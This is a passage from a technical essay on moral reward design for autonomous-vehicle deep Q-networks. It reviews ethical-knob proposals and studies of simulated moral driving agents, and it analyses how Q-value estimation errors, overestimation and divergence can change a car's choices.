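When principles conflict, someone has to choose between them. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) explores leaving that choice to the passenger, who would use a control with settings for different moral approaches to unavoidable accidents. The manufacturer would still have to offer the settings and make sure that the car follows them.

In a DQN, the knob could set the weight of the passenger's death in the reward. Designers would then either include the setting in the state and vary it during training, or train a separate network for each setting. Turning the knob could have an abrupt effect. With the three manoeuvres above, moving it from 1 to 1.4 changes nothing, but going from 1.4 to 1.6 removes a risk of 0.20 from the passenger and gives the pedestrian a risk of 0.30.

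In many situations, the choice of ethical setting would make no difference to what the car does. In *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, Millan Blanquel (2021) built a decision program with utilitarian, Rawlsian, Kantian, altruistic and egoistic settings, all within legal limits. The program ranks whom to protect and does not learn from rewards. In one simulated scene, the car turned left under all five settings. In another, it went straight under the utilitarian setting but turned left under the altruistic setting to spare the pedestrians, at greater risk to its passengers.

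One objection to personal settings is that they can create a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone acts in their own interest and ends up worse off. Suppose a car can only brake or steer into the wall, and each person is the pedestrian as often as the passenger. If all cars weigh both equally, they steer into the wall and the average risk is 0.10. If all passengers favour themselves, the cars brake and the average risk is 0.15. But each person can remove their own risk as a passenger by choosing the selfish setting, whatever everyone else does. This is a good argument for giving every car the same setting.

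How strong it is in practice depends on what people would choose. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked participants in four experiments to program their car to save either five pedestrians or the driver. Most chose to save the pedestrians, although the perceived risk of injury affected their answers. However, the participants were in no actual danger when they chose. Millan Blanquel cites surveys in which most people approved of utilitarian cars but would not buy one and did not want the government to impose them.

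A more basic problem is that the pedestrian has no say. Passengers can choose to accept more risk themselves, but when they set the knob to favor their own safety, they are deciding for a stranger. The German Ethics Commission's rule that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people would exclude at least some selfish settings. A knob that only let passengers take on more risk would avoid this objection, but passengers who wanted protection would have little use for it.

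Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, opposed adjustable ethics settings before Contissa and colleagues proposed theirs. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects a mandatory setting as well as personal ones, on both utilitarian and duty-based grounds, and concludes that the only plausible option is to have no ethics settings. It is hard to see how a DQN could meet that demand, because its reward has to put a number on each kind of harm. A car that counts everyone equally still has an ethics setting, which its manufacturer has chosen.

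## Moral driving agents trained so far and what they showed

A few research groups have used moral rewards to train simulated cars. Vakili and colleagues describe in detail a DQN trained this way, which puts avoiding injuries to people ahead of avoiding damage and making progress. They tested it in three emergencies in CARLA, including one that closely resembles the parked-van example.

### What the car receives and can do

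The state includes the car's own position, speed, acceleration and heading, and the distance, relative speed and type of each nearby object. It also includes traffic lights and the road layout, where available, and a flag that marks the signals as unreliable.

The simulator models a child as a pedestrian, so the car can't value children differently from adults or learn to take extra care around them. Vakili and colleagues mention the relative positions of other road users in their introduction, but their list of state variables has only distances. If the network receives only distances, its input can show that a cyclist is four metres away but not on which side, so it can't learn which way to steer.

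The nine actions combine three pedal choices (coast, brake or accelerate) with three steering choices (straight, left or right). Vakili and colleagues cap the steering angle to keep the car stable. They set the brake to either 0 or 1, and in CARLA 1 means full braking. Unless they scaled this down, the car can brake moderately only by alternating between full braking and coasting.

The rest of the design is a standard DQN with the four-term reward. Vakili and colleagues used the DQN program from the public software library Stable-Baselines3 and trained until the average return stopped improving over 500,000 steps. They don't say how often the car makes a decision, but at five decisions a second, 500,000 steps would be about 28 hours of driving.

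Early in training, the car alternated between sudden braking and sudden acceleration. Later it became steadier, and Vakili and colleagues reported observing that it began to respond to where others were heading instead of only to immediate danger. Q-learning should produce this change once the penalty for a crash has spread back to earlier decisions.

### Three emergencies

In the first scenario, the car approached a junction where the traffic lights had failed, and it consistently slowed down before crossing. When it could no longer avoid a crash, it often had a side impact with another vehicle instead of hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

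In the second, a cyclist suddenly swerves into the car's lane. The car usually braked and steered away at the same time. It still hit some cyclists, but at lower speeds, and injured fewer than a policy trained only for efficiency.

In the third and hardest scenario, a child chasing a ball runs out from behind a parked vehicle. In most trials, the car slowed sharply and tried to steer around the child. When it still hit the child, it was moving more slowly than a car whose policy was driven mainly by progress along the route. In a small fraction of trials, it responded too late because it was already committed to another manoeuvre, such as overtaking.

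Vakili and colleagues conclude that the car distributed risk in line with its reward, sparing pedestrians and cyclists even when this put its own passengers or people in other cars in more danger. This shows that the training worked, but not whether the distribution is right. The people in the car that gets hit at the junction may not have contributed to the danger. Vakili and colleagues also don't give a source for their injury estimates for people in cars, although the choice of a side impact depends on them.

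### Hard braking and stops in the junction

The car learned some undesirable behaviour. It sometimes braked so abruptly that it could have caused a rear-end crash in dense traffic, and it sometimes stopped in the middle of a junction, where human drivers wouldn't expect it. Vakili and colleagues add that an extreme evasive manoeuvre could injure the passengers, for instance through whiplash, or cause a second collision.

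A small progress reward helps to explain the stops. Suppose the car earns 1 point for leaving the junction and loses 1,000 for a crash. If it waits for ten seconds at five decisions a second, a γ of 0.99 reduces the point to about 0.6, so it loses only 0.4 points by waiting. The car should then wait whenever this avoids a crash risk of more than 1 in 2,500. That would be sensible at the stop line but may be a bad idea in the middle of the junction, and the DQN cannot learn this if the simulated drivers always stop for a stationary car.

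The reward also seems to count only the car's own collisions. If the car brakes hard and the two vehicles behind it crash into each other, it loses no points.

### Missing numbers and a weak comparison

Vakili and colleagues say they recorded collision rates, impact speeds, injury probabilities, passenger comfort and how often the car completed its route, but they publish none of these figures. Their only graph of results plots the average return during training. They describe everything else with phrases such as "in most trials", without saying how many trials they ran.

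Differences in crash rates are hard to detect without many trials. Suppose one policy hits the child in 30% of runs and another in 20%. Testers need about 290 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. With only a few dozen runs, the more dangerous policy could easily appear safer.

The comparison is also unclear. In the abstract, Vakili and colleagues claim that their DQN is safer than "a conventional collision-avoidance strategy". In the results, they compare it with an efficiency-trained policy in the cyclist scenario and a progress-trained policy in the child scenario, and they name no comparison for the failed-signal scenario. A car with a large penalty for injuries is expected to injure fewer people than a car rewarded for getting ahead. A fairer baseline would be the same DQN with one flat penalty for any collision. Any difference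 would then come from the moral part of the reward, which weights injuries by speed and vulnerability.

The car also benefits from perfect detection. Vakili and colleagues took each object's position, speed and type directly from CARLA, and they acknowledge that real sensors can miss a child or misclassify an object. The problem may be worse than they suggest, because CARLA's data include the child's position even while the parked vehicle hides the child. They don't mention removing hidden people from the state, and if they didn't, the car could learn to slow down for a child that no sensor could have detected.

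They also varied the starting positions and speeds slightly to keep the policy from fitting particular configurations. This suggests that they trained the car on the same three scenarios they tested it on, in which case we can learn little from the tests about how it would handle a fourth. They don't report how the behaviour changes with the reward weights, although they recommend analysing this in future work. Their study makes it plausible that a DQN can learn to protect vulnerable road users in a few simulated scenes, but it doesn't establish that the car is safer than one with an ordinary emergency braking system.

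### Stronger tests of emergency driving

Other researchers have used more demanding comparisons. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) compares policies trained with two different reward functions against a car that only brakes in a straight line. For each, it reports the collision rate and the risk of severe injury, separately for pedestrians and for cars and their occupants, so readers can check whether protecting pedestrians put people in cars at greater risk. The policy trained with the second reward function did better than straight-line braking on all four measures.

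The results also depend on the car's speed and the time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed. The hardest cases had less than 0.9 seconds left at more than 15 m/s (54 km/h), because the car can't brake in time. At 15 m/s, a pedestrian 0.9 seconds away is 13.5 metres ahead, but a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop. At 20 m/s, the pedestrian is 18 metres ahead, and the car still hits them at about 38 km/h. Steering can help in these cases, so they are where a learned policy can improve most on braking alone.

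The tests in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection Using Deep Q-Network* (2021) would suit a moral DQN well, although the paper doesn't deal with dilemmas. The networks trained at a three-way junction without traffic lights and were also tested at a four-way junction they had never encountered. An episode counted as successful only if the car hit no pedestrian, finished in time and kept to the speed limit, so a car that avoided collisions by standing still in the junction would fail. The networks were compared with CARLA's own rule-based driver, which mainly uses the time to collision to decide when to cross. The cars learned to slow down and wait for pedestrians.

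### A Rawlsian DQN with a camera

Qian, Guo and colleagues (2023) based their DQN on Rawls's maximin principle, which puts the worst-off first. They changed the reward to account for priorities and introduced accident-prioritised replay, which gives accidents more weight in training than a standard buffer does.

The state comes from a colour camera at the front of a simulated car. The images go into Xception, an image-processing network with relatively few weights. Xception filters each input channel separately and then mixes the results, instead of doing both in a single operation as an ordinary convolutional layer does. For a layer with 3 × 3 filters that turns 64 channels into 128, this reduces the weights from about 74,000 to about 8,800.

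An object list taken straight from the simulator gives the network an unrealistic advantage, because it can include a child hidden by a van. Camera images avoid this problem, but a front camera also misses a motorcyclist behind the car or a cyclist right beside it, so the person most at risk if the car swerves may be missing from the state. A single image also doesn't show how fast people are moving, so the network needs several consecutive images or another source of speed data.

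Qian and colleagues compared their system with a conventional DQN and found its decisions more stable and easier to interpret. Neither quality means that fewer people get hurt, since a car can make the same bad choice every time. Their system changes both the replay and the reward, so the comparison can't show which change caused these differences.

They also asked people about the car's final decision, and most accepted it. This is useful to know for a product that strangers have to share the road with. It's much weaker evidence for the Rawlsian principle, because people can accept a decision they don't think is the best one, and they might have accepted a utilitarian decision too.

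### An ethical knob and a list of known cases

Vakili, Amirkhani and Mashadi also published a 2024 paper in *Expert Systems with Applications*, subtitled *An Applied Ethical Knob*, on a DQN for unavoidable crashes. Vakili and colleagues cite it in their 2025 paper as an example of work that puts the probability of injury or death into the reward. An adjustable ethical knob requires more testing because each setting can produce a different policy. If testers need 290 runs to compare one policy with another, five settings take 1,450 runs per scenario, plus the runs for the comparison policy.

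A DQN can also serve as a fallback, choosing the action only when the car's situation doesn't match any on a list of known cases with fixed priorities. People can inspect and debate the list in advance, which is an advantage over using a single network. But the network then decides the cases that nobody has thought through. Two almost identical situations could also be treated differently if only one matches the list, so designers would have to check that the list and the reward reflect the same priorities.

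### Protecting the people in the car behind

Hard braking is a moral problem when someone is following closely. Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, studied this problem with three vehicles in a line that communicate by radio. The front vehicle makes an emergency stop, and the rear one brakes as hard as it can after a short delay. The middle vehicle learns to brake in a way that minimizes the total harm to all three.

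Wang and colleagues didn't use a DQN. They trained the middle vehicle with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), two methods that can choose any braking force instead of picking from a list. In their harm model, the harm to each vehicle in a collision is the square of the relative speed, multiplied by the other vehicle's share of their combined mass:

harm to vehicle 1 = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × (relative speed)²

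The lighter vehicle therefore suffers more harm. But the two shares always add up to 1, so the total harm is the square of the relative speed, and mass affects only how that harm is divided. A policy that minimizes this total is utilitarian in a strict sense, because it can trade harm to the people in a small car one for one against harm to the people in a lorry.

In one test, the front and rear vehicles travel at 20 m/s and the middle one at 18 m/s, with gaps of 7 metres between them. The middle vehicle can brake at up to 7 m/s² and the others at up to 6 m/s². The middle vehicle starts braking 0.5 seconds after the front one, and the rear vehicle 0.8 seconds after it. Full braking is a poor choice for the middle vehicle here. It would stop about 8 metres short of the front vehicle, but the rear vehicle hits it before it stops, at a relative speed of about 19 km/h. If the middle vehicle brakes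 at only 5.2 m/s², it would still stop just short of the front vehicle, and the relative speed of the first impact from behind drops to about 8 km/h, which reduces the harm from that impact to about a sixth.

Wang and colleagues compared the learned policies with full braking and with a formula that calculates the best constant braking force. The formula caused less harm than full braking, and both learned policies had lower average harm than the formula at every total distance tested. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with a policy trained for progress, because the formula is already meant to minimize total harm. The learned policies also have the advantage of being able to change how hard they brake along the way.

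PPO and SAC sometimes produced different behaviour from the same reward. In a scenario where the front vehicle was only 5 metres ahead, the PPO policy accelerated and then braked fully, which left more room for the vehicle behind. The SAC policy braked most of the time and kept further from the vehicle in front. The choice of algorithm can thus affect who gets the larger safety margin, even though designers usually make that choice for technical reasons.

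One possible cause is that Wang and colleagues added shaping penalties for small gaps and short times to collision. They didn't derive the penalties from a potential function, so the penalties can change which policy is best, and a slightly different balance between the front and rear gaps may give almost the same return.

The experiment is also much simpler than driving on a city street. All three vehicles stay in one lane, there are no pedestrians, and the middle vehicle receives the others' speeds and braking capacities by radio. The rear vehicle always brakes fully, whereas a human driver might hesitate or swerve.

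### Other moral agents and how they compare

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a car on recorded traffic with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. They trained it to keep the risk to road users within a limit, instead of making that risk one more term in the reward. Their system estimates the collision risk for pedestrians and cyclists from the paths these people took in the recordings, with random noise added. A car on the road can't know these paths in advance, so the risk estimates are probably better than they would be in practice.

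Mbrice and colleagues trained their agent on the preferences of two human raters. It matched the casualty-minimizing answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%).

Moral driving can also involve helping people. *AMULED*, which uses large language models to deal with moral uncertainty, includes a toy road with five lanes. The car should avoid the slower cars around it, change lanes as little as possible and rescue elderly women trapped in some of the cars, which it does by driving through their positions. Its state consists of six numbers, the distances to the nearest car and the nearest trapped woman in its own lane and in the lanes on either side. A lane with one trapped woman therefore looks the same to the car as a lane with three if the nearest woman is equally far away in both, so the car can't look past the nearest woman in each lane to plan how to rescue as many as possible.

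The table compares the systems trained for moral choices in traffic.

| System | Learning method | Input and choices | Moral principle | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vakili and colleagues | DQN | Object list; nine combinations of pedals and steering | Fewest and mildest injuries, with heavier penalties for hitting vulnerable road users | A policy trained for efficiency or progress | Fewer cyclist injuries and slower impacts with the child, without figures |
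| Qian and colleagues | DQN with accident-prioritised replay | Front-camera images | Protection of the worst-off | Conventional DQN | More stable decisions, which most survey respondents accepted |
| Wang and colleagues | PPO and SAC | Positions and speeds of three vehicles; any braking or acceleration within limits | Least total harm | Full braking and the best constant braking | Lower average harm than both |
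| Li and Okhrin | SAC with a limit on risk | Surrounding traffic and its recent past; sideways position, speed and planning time | Low risk to all road users | Several other methods | Lower ethical risk without worse driving |
| Mbrice and colleagues | PPO with human preferences | 40 numbers; keep course, swerve left or swerve right | Fewest casualties | The same method without human feedback | 42.5% agreement with the principle, and substantially more without the feedback |

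The five systems can't be fairly ranked by their results because each used its own scenarios and measure of success. Only two are DQNs, and Wang and colleagues, who did not use a DQN, showed the clearest gain over a strong competing method. Researchers could test whether a DQN is a good choice for these decisions by running the systems on a common set of scenarios and reporting injuries separately for each group of road users.

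### From the simulator to the road

None of the results in the table comes from a public road. Vakili and colleagues recommend controlled trials or tests on closed tracks as the next step. They note that their simulation lacks, among other things, sensor errors, eye contact and gestures between drivers and pedestrians, and traffic law. Without right-of-way rules, for example, the car can learn to pull out in front of simulated drivers if they always brake for it. A real driver who has right of way may not expect that.

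They also worry that the network might respond too slowly in an emergency because it has to evaluate many possible actions. This seems unlikely to be a serious problem. With 40 inputs, the network evaluates all nine actions in a single run of about 144,000 multiplications, one per weight. Even a slow processor that manages a billion multiplications per second finishes in about 0.14 milliseconds, far less time than perception and the brakes take. A car at 50 km/h travels 2 millimetres in that time.

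Fitting the DQN into the rest of the car is harder. Vakili and colleagues expect it to work alongside fixed rules and fail-safes for situations outside its training. The car's moral behaviour then depends on which component has priority. If a separate emergency brake always acts first, the car will brake in its lane whenever a child runs out, whatever Q-value the network assigns to swerving.

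## How errors in estimated values change the choice

A DQN applies its designers' moral priorities only by comparing estimated Q-values, which always contain errors. In the parked-van example, the true Q-values are −2 for keeping speed and −0.5 for slowing down. If the network overestimates the first by 0.76 and underestimates the second by 0.76, the estimates become −1.24 and −1.26, and the car keeps its speed. It then hits someone in 30 of every 1,000 passes instead of 5, although each error is less than 1% of the 100-point penalty for a hit.

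It takes much larger errors to change the choice made after the child has appeared. The two manoeuvres differ by 30 points in the fast state F and by 15 in the slow state S, so equal and opposite errors would have to exceed 15 points in F or 7.5 in S. The choice of speed is more sensitive to errors because it comes before the danger arises, when the penalty is weighted by the danger's small probability. If the child stepped out once in 1,000 passes and the penalty for a hit were 10,000 points, keeping speed would still be worth −2 and slowing down −0.5. Errors of less than 0.01% of the penalty could then reverse the choice.

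### Low average error, wrong choice

Suppose one network overestimates all six Q-values in the example by 10 points. Its mean squared error is 100, but it makes the right choice in every state. A second network is exact in F and S, but in front of the van it rates keeping speed 0.8 too high and slowing down 0.8 too low, so it makes the wrong choice there. Its mean squared error is 0.21. Training is designed to reduce squared error, and by that measure the second network is far better.

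*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reports that a DQN played Pong optimally even though it slightly overestimated its own results. However, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists three causes of instability in deep Q-learning, one of which is the sensitivity of greedy choice to noise in the estimates.

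Testers can check a ranking by restarting the simulator in the same state, forcing each action in turn and letting the trained policy drive from there. In the parked-van example, they would need about 600 runs per action to bring the standard error of the difference down to half the 1.5-point gap. That many runs is feasible for one state but not for every state a car might encounter.

### A limit on the loss

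If every Q-value is within ε of the truth, there is a limit to how much the errors can cost. (This ε is the size of the largest error and has nothing to do with the exploration rate.) The chosen action can look at most ε too good and the best action at most ε too bad, so a single choice loses at most 2ε. The car may make such a mistake at every later step too, with each loss discounted:

total loss ≤ 2ε + 2εγ + 2εγ² + … = 2ε / (1 − γ)

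If every estimated Q-value is within ε of its optimal value, always choosing the action with the highest estimate gives an expected discounted return at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the optimum, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 200ε. Singh and Yee (1994) proved this in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* by extending an earlier result of Dimitri Bertsekas to Q-learning.

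The result means that tiny errors cannot lead to arbitrarily bad driving. It also gives designers a simple test: if the best action in a state beats the next one by more than 2ε, the car will choose it. But the guaranteed limit is usually too loose to be useful. With errors of up to 0.75 points and γ = 0.99, the loss could be as much as 150 points, more than the penalty for a hit. To guarantee a loss below 1 point, every estimate would have to be accurate to within 0.005 points.

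The formula doesn't apply to the parked-van example because γ is 1 there, which means dividing by zero. The same reasoning still works, because the car makes one choice in P and reaches a second one in only a tenth of passes. The loss is therefore at most 2ε + 0.1 × 2ε = 2.2ε. With errors of 0.76, this bound is 1.67 points, close to the 1.5 points the car loses.

Designers can't calculate ε because they don't know the true Q-values. Singh and Yee suggest using the largest amount δ by which the estimates violate the Bellman equation, which a learner can at least approximate from experience. Because ε is at most δ / (1 − γ), the limit on the loss becomes 2δ / (1 − γ)², or 20,000δ at γ = 0.99. A designer would still have to find the largest violation among all states, including those the simulator never visited. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will make the errors small.

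A small loss in points can also have serious consequences. Singh and Yee warn that, with heavy discounting, a policy that never reaches its goal can score almost as well as one that does. In the parked-van example, a loss of 1.5 points means six times as many hits. And in a dilemma where braking has a 40% chance of hitting the child and swerving has a 41% chance of hitting the cyclist, an error that loses only 1 point, and so is minor under the limit, can move nearly all the risk from the child to the cyclist.

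### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Even errors that average out to zero can distort training, because a DQN builds its targets from the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose nine manoeuvres are equally good and the network's errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one is too low only if all nine are, which happens once in 512 cases. Nine random points divide an interval into ten parts of equal average length, so the highest lies nine tenths of the way up. The average excess is therefore

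−ε + 0.9 × 2ε = 0.8ε

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general formula for the expected excess in the highest estimated value, ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) for n actions. The excess in the target is γ times this. It is largest when all actions are equally good and disappears when the best one leads by more than 2ε. They expected the problem to be worse in navigation, where many movements lead to almost equally good places, than in games with few good moves. A car choosing among nine slightly different accelerations resembles the navigation case.

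The highest estimate can be too high even if the errors are not independent or evenly spread. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, if m actions are equally good and their errors sum to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. For nine actions with a root-mean-square error of 10 points, that is at least 3.5 points.

This can make a dangerous speed look acceptable. Suppose nine manoeuvres are available in F, each worth −30, and the network's errors range up to 20 points. The highest estimate is then −30 + 16 = −14 on average. The target for keeping speed averages 1 + 0.1 × (−14) = −0.4, slightly above the true value of −0.5 for slowing down. If the network's estimate for slowing down is roughly right, perhaps because the car has spent more time in the slow state, the car will learn to keep its speed.

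Bootstrapping passes the excess on to earlier states, where the next maximum can add more. If every state offered nine equally good actions and the errors stayed the same size, the excess could reach about 79ε at γ = 0.99. Thrun and Schwartz tested the effect with a simulated robot that had five possible movements and earned 1 point for reaching a goal. Their best method failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. One of their neural networks often gave values 10 or more points above the correct ones, although no return could exceed 1. They used small networks in 1993, so their numbers don't apply to a modern DQN, but a DQN still takes the maximum over inaccurate estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* found overestimation by DQN in all 49 Atari games tested, and in Asterix and Wizard of Wor the scores dropped just as the estimates began to rise sharply.

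### What double DQN corrects

Double DQN uses the current network to choose the next action and the target network to estimate that action's value. If the two networks had independent errors, the target network would be just as likely to underestimate the chosen action's value as to overestimate it. With nine equally good manoeuvres, the average overestimate would fall from 0.8ε to 0.

The target network is an older copy of the online network, though, so the two share many errors. If each error had a 50% chance of staying the same since the last copy and were otherwise replaced by a new one, the excess would be 0.4ε. Right after a copy, the two networks are identical, so double DQN has no effect. A tuned version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* therefore copied the network every 30,000 frames instead of every 10,000.

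Double DQN raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score, but in Centipede the score fell from 63% to 21%. Van Hasselt introduced the method in *Double Q-learning* and showed that it sometimes underestimates the value of the best action. If noise makes the first network choose braking in F one time in ten, the average value passed back is 0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × (−60) = −33, which is lower than the best action's −30. That would make the car more cautious about driving fast, but the same effect in S would make slowing down look worse than it is.

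### Estimates that grow without limit

Sometimes an error gets larger every time training tries to correct it. This happens in the earlier example of a network with a single weight w, which values one state at w and the next at 2w although all rewards are 0. With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, updating the first state gives

new w = w + 0.1 × (0.99 × 2w − w) = 1.098w

If training updates only the first state, w is about 11,500 times as large after 100 updates. A starting weight of 0.01 grows to about 115, even though the learner has never received a reward.

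This divergence requires function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together, which researchers call the *deadly triad*. If a table stored a separate value for each state, updating the first state's estimate would not change the second's, and the first would settle at 0.99 times the second. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return of 0, and each update would shrink w by 10%.

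Off-policy data can make w grow by changing how often each state is updated. Suppose the second state is a traffic jam that ends with a probability of 1 in 20 at each step. A learner that updates every state as often as it visits it will update the jam 20 times on average for each update of the first state. In expectation, these 21 updates shrink w by about a third. But if the training data contain both states equally often, w grows by about 7% with each pair of updates. A replay buffer that covers every part of the journey can therefore still make w grow if it contains the states in the wrong proportions.

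Estimated values can diverge even without a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites an example Leemon Baird published in 1995, which needs only a handful of states and a linear formula. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 1997 that values can also diverge with nonlinear approximation, the kind a DQN uses.

### How often DQNs diverge in practice

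Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) tested how much of this theory matters for DQNs in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. They trained 336 variants on 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so the true values had to lie within ±1 / (1 − 0.99), or ±100. They counted any estimate outside this range as *soft divergence*.

The estimated values did not grow without limit in any run, but impossible values were common. They appeared at some point in 61% of the runs that used ordinary Q-learning without a target network, compared with about 10% for double DQN. The standard DQN target was also among the most stable. A fourth variant, which reduced overestimation but took its values from the current network, produced impossible values in 33% of runs. The separate network and the correction for overestimation therefore both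 seem to help.

| Change in training | Method | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 real rewards before bootstrapping | Q-learning without a target network | 94% → 21% |
| From small to larger networks | Q-learning without a target network | 53% → 67% |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | Q-learning without a target network | 52% → 77% |
| From uniform to strongly prioritised replay | Double DQN | 2% → 23% |

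The last two rows give reason for caution with moral driving agents. Qian and colleagues replayed accidents more often when training their Rawlsian DQN. This is a sensible way to learn from rare harm, but it also changes the mixture of training data. Van Hasselt and colleagues prioritised steps with large errors rather than accidents, so their figures don't measure the risk for the Rawlsian DQN. They do suggest that its designers should check its estimated values as well as its behaviour.

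Many estimates rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues found a similar pattern on a small scale in the two-state example. When they added a second adjustable number to the formula, the values seemed to diverge at first but then returned to 0. Play was usually poor in runs with impossible values, although it was reasonably good in some runs with values around 1,000, presumably because the order of the actions was still roughly right.

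A driving program can easily include a check for impossible values. If a car can earn at most 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, no value can exceed 100, so an estimate of +250 must be wrong. But the check would not detect an estimate of −1.2 for keeping speed when the correct value is −2, and an error of that size is enough to make the choice of speed unreliable. The experiments also lasted only about 20 million frames per run, and the program limited all rewards to the same narrow range, so none of the games involved penalties of very different sizes.

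### What theory explains

The convergence theorem for tables doesn't cover any of these systems, and its replacements are much weaker. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) proved in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* that a target network can guarantee convergence even with off-policy data and a nonlinear network. Their proof requires some regularity conditions and a well-chosen interval between target-network updates. It also concerns *policy evaluation*, estimating the values of one fixed policy. A DQN's task is harder because the action with the highest estimated value in its target can change whenever the weights do.

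For Q-learning itself, most results concern linear formulas, which multiply fixed features of the state and action by weights and add the results. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) describes a proof for linear Q-learning with a target network and *truncation*, which limits the estimates to a set range. The guarantee holds only up to the error that the linear formula makes unavoidable. The paper adds that the usual theory with a constant learning rate still doesn't fully explain why target networks help. This fits the two-state example, where a target network alone slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

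However, linear Q-learning may be less prone to diverge than its reputation suggests. In 2024, Sean Meyn proved that its weights stay bounded under a particular exploration rule, without a target network or any other change. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, showed how fast the average squared size of the weights falls to a bounded range. They also ran the unmodified method on Baird's example, and the weights stayed bounded over 1,500 steps.

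This doesn't contradict the 11,500-fold growth in the two-state case, where training updates one state and ignores the other. In Liu and colleagues' setting, the learner updates the states it passes through while mostly taking the actions it currently rates highest. Its chance of taking an action also changes smoothly with the estimates. The proof doesn't apply to the ε-greedy rule, because when two estimates are almost equal, a tiny change in either can abruptly switch the car's usual action. It doesn't cover a replay buffer either.

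Bounded values can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues stress that the table version converges to the true Q-values, while the linear version is only guaranteed to reach a bounded set. Estimates of −1.24 for keeping speed and −1.26 for slowing down are both bounded, but slowing down could still be the better choice. The theory makes it less likely that a car's estimates will grow without limit, but it gives no reason to trust their order.

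Including more real rewards in the target before bootstrapping has better theoretical support. Lee (2024) proved in *Analysis of Off-Policy Multi-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that such methods converge off-policy with a linear formula if the number of steps is large enough. In the traffic-jam example, 13 steps would be enough to make w shrink even if training updated only the first state. By then the jam has ended in almost half of all cases, which brings the average target slightly below w. However, longer targets are noisier, and they also reflect any random swerves the car made while exploring, unless the program corrects for them.

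### Why a bigger network isn't a cure

The *universal approximation theorem* states that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes over a limited range of inputs. The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, so a large DQN can still get the Q-values wrong if training does not find them.

In the two-state example, w = 0 gives exactly the right values, but training moves away from it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the correct solution in a similar two-state case a "repelling equilibrium". A learner stays at this solution only if it starts exactly on it, and otherwise drifts further and further away. Another obstacle, cited by Liu and colleagues, is that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when a linear formula could represent the true Q-values exactly. This means that no known method can do it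 efficiently in every case.

A more flexible function can also make the estimates worse. One experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* fitted curves to exact values at a few sampled states. The more flexible curve passed through all the samples but was less accurate between them, which increased the overestimation. Van Hasselt and colleagues' larger networks produced impossible values more often under ordinary Q-learning, although the best scores also came from larger networks. Designers therefore have good reason to use a large network, but its size does not guarantee reliable estimates.

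True values in driving can also change abruptly, which makes them harder to estimate. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in about 12 metres. If any hit carries a flat penalty of 100 points and the outcome is certain, braking is worth −100 when the child is just inside that distance and 0 when she is just outside it. The usual kind of neural network is a continuous function, so its estimate must pass through the values in between, and somewhere near 12 metres it must be wrong by at least about 50 points. A penalty that depends on impact speed avoids the jump, because a car that only just fails to stop is hardly moving when it hits her.

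### Values that no single policy can achieve

*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) identified another source of error, called *delusional bias*. Each Q-learning target assumes that the car will take the best action in the next state, but there may be no network weights that select the assumed actions in two different states. The targets are then based on a combination of choices that the car can never make.

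Suppose a child can run out in two equally likely scenes that a small network can't tell apart. In the first, braking is worth −5 and swerving −60, and in the second these values are swapped. The car does the same thing in both scenes, so it loses 32.5 points on average. But training might fit the network to one scene at a time, and each time use −5 to estimate the value of the earlier choice of speed. If a child runs out on one pass in ten, keeping speed then seems to be worth 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.5, when its real value is 1 + 0.1 × (−32.5) = −2.25. Slowing down is worth −0.5, so the error makes the car keep its speed when it should slow down.

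Lu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a chain of four states. At the start, the learner can collect 0.3 points, after which it has a 10% chance of reaching the last state and otherwise stops. It can also move along the chain one state at a time. Moving on from the last state earns 2 points. Their linear formula can't give moving on the higher value in both the second and the third state, because the same weight would have to be positive for one and negative for the other.

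The best policy the formula can express collects the 0.3 points and, if it reaches the last state, the 2 points too, so it is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Q-learning instead settled on a policy worth 0.3. Its updates kept pushing the estimates toward favoring moving on in both middle states, and the resulting compromise made it choose the wrong action in the last state. When Lu and colleagues left out the conflicting updates, Q-learning found the better policy.

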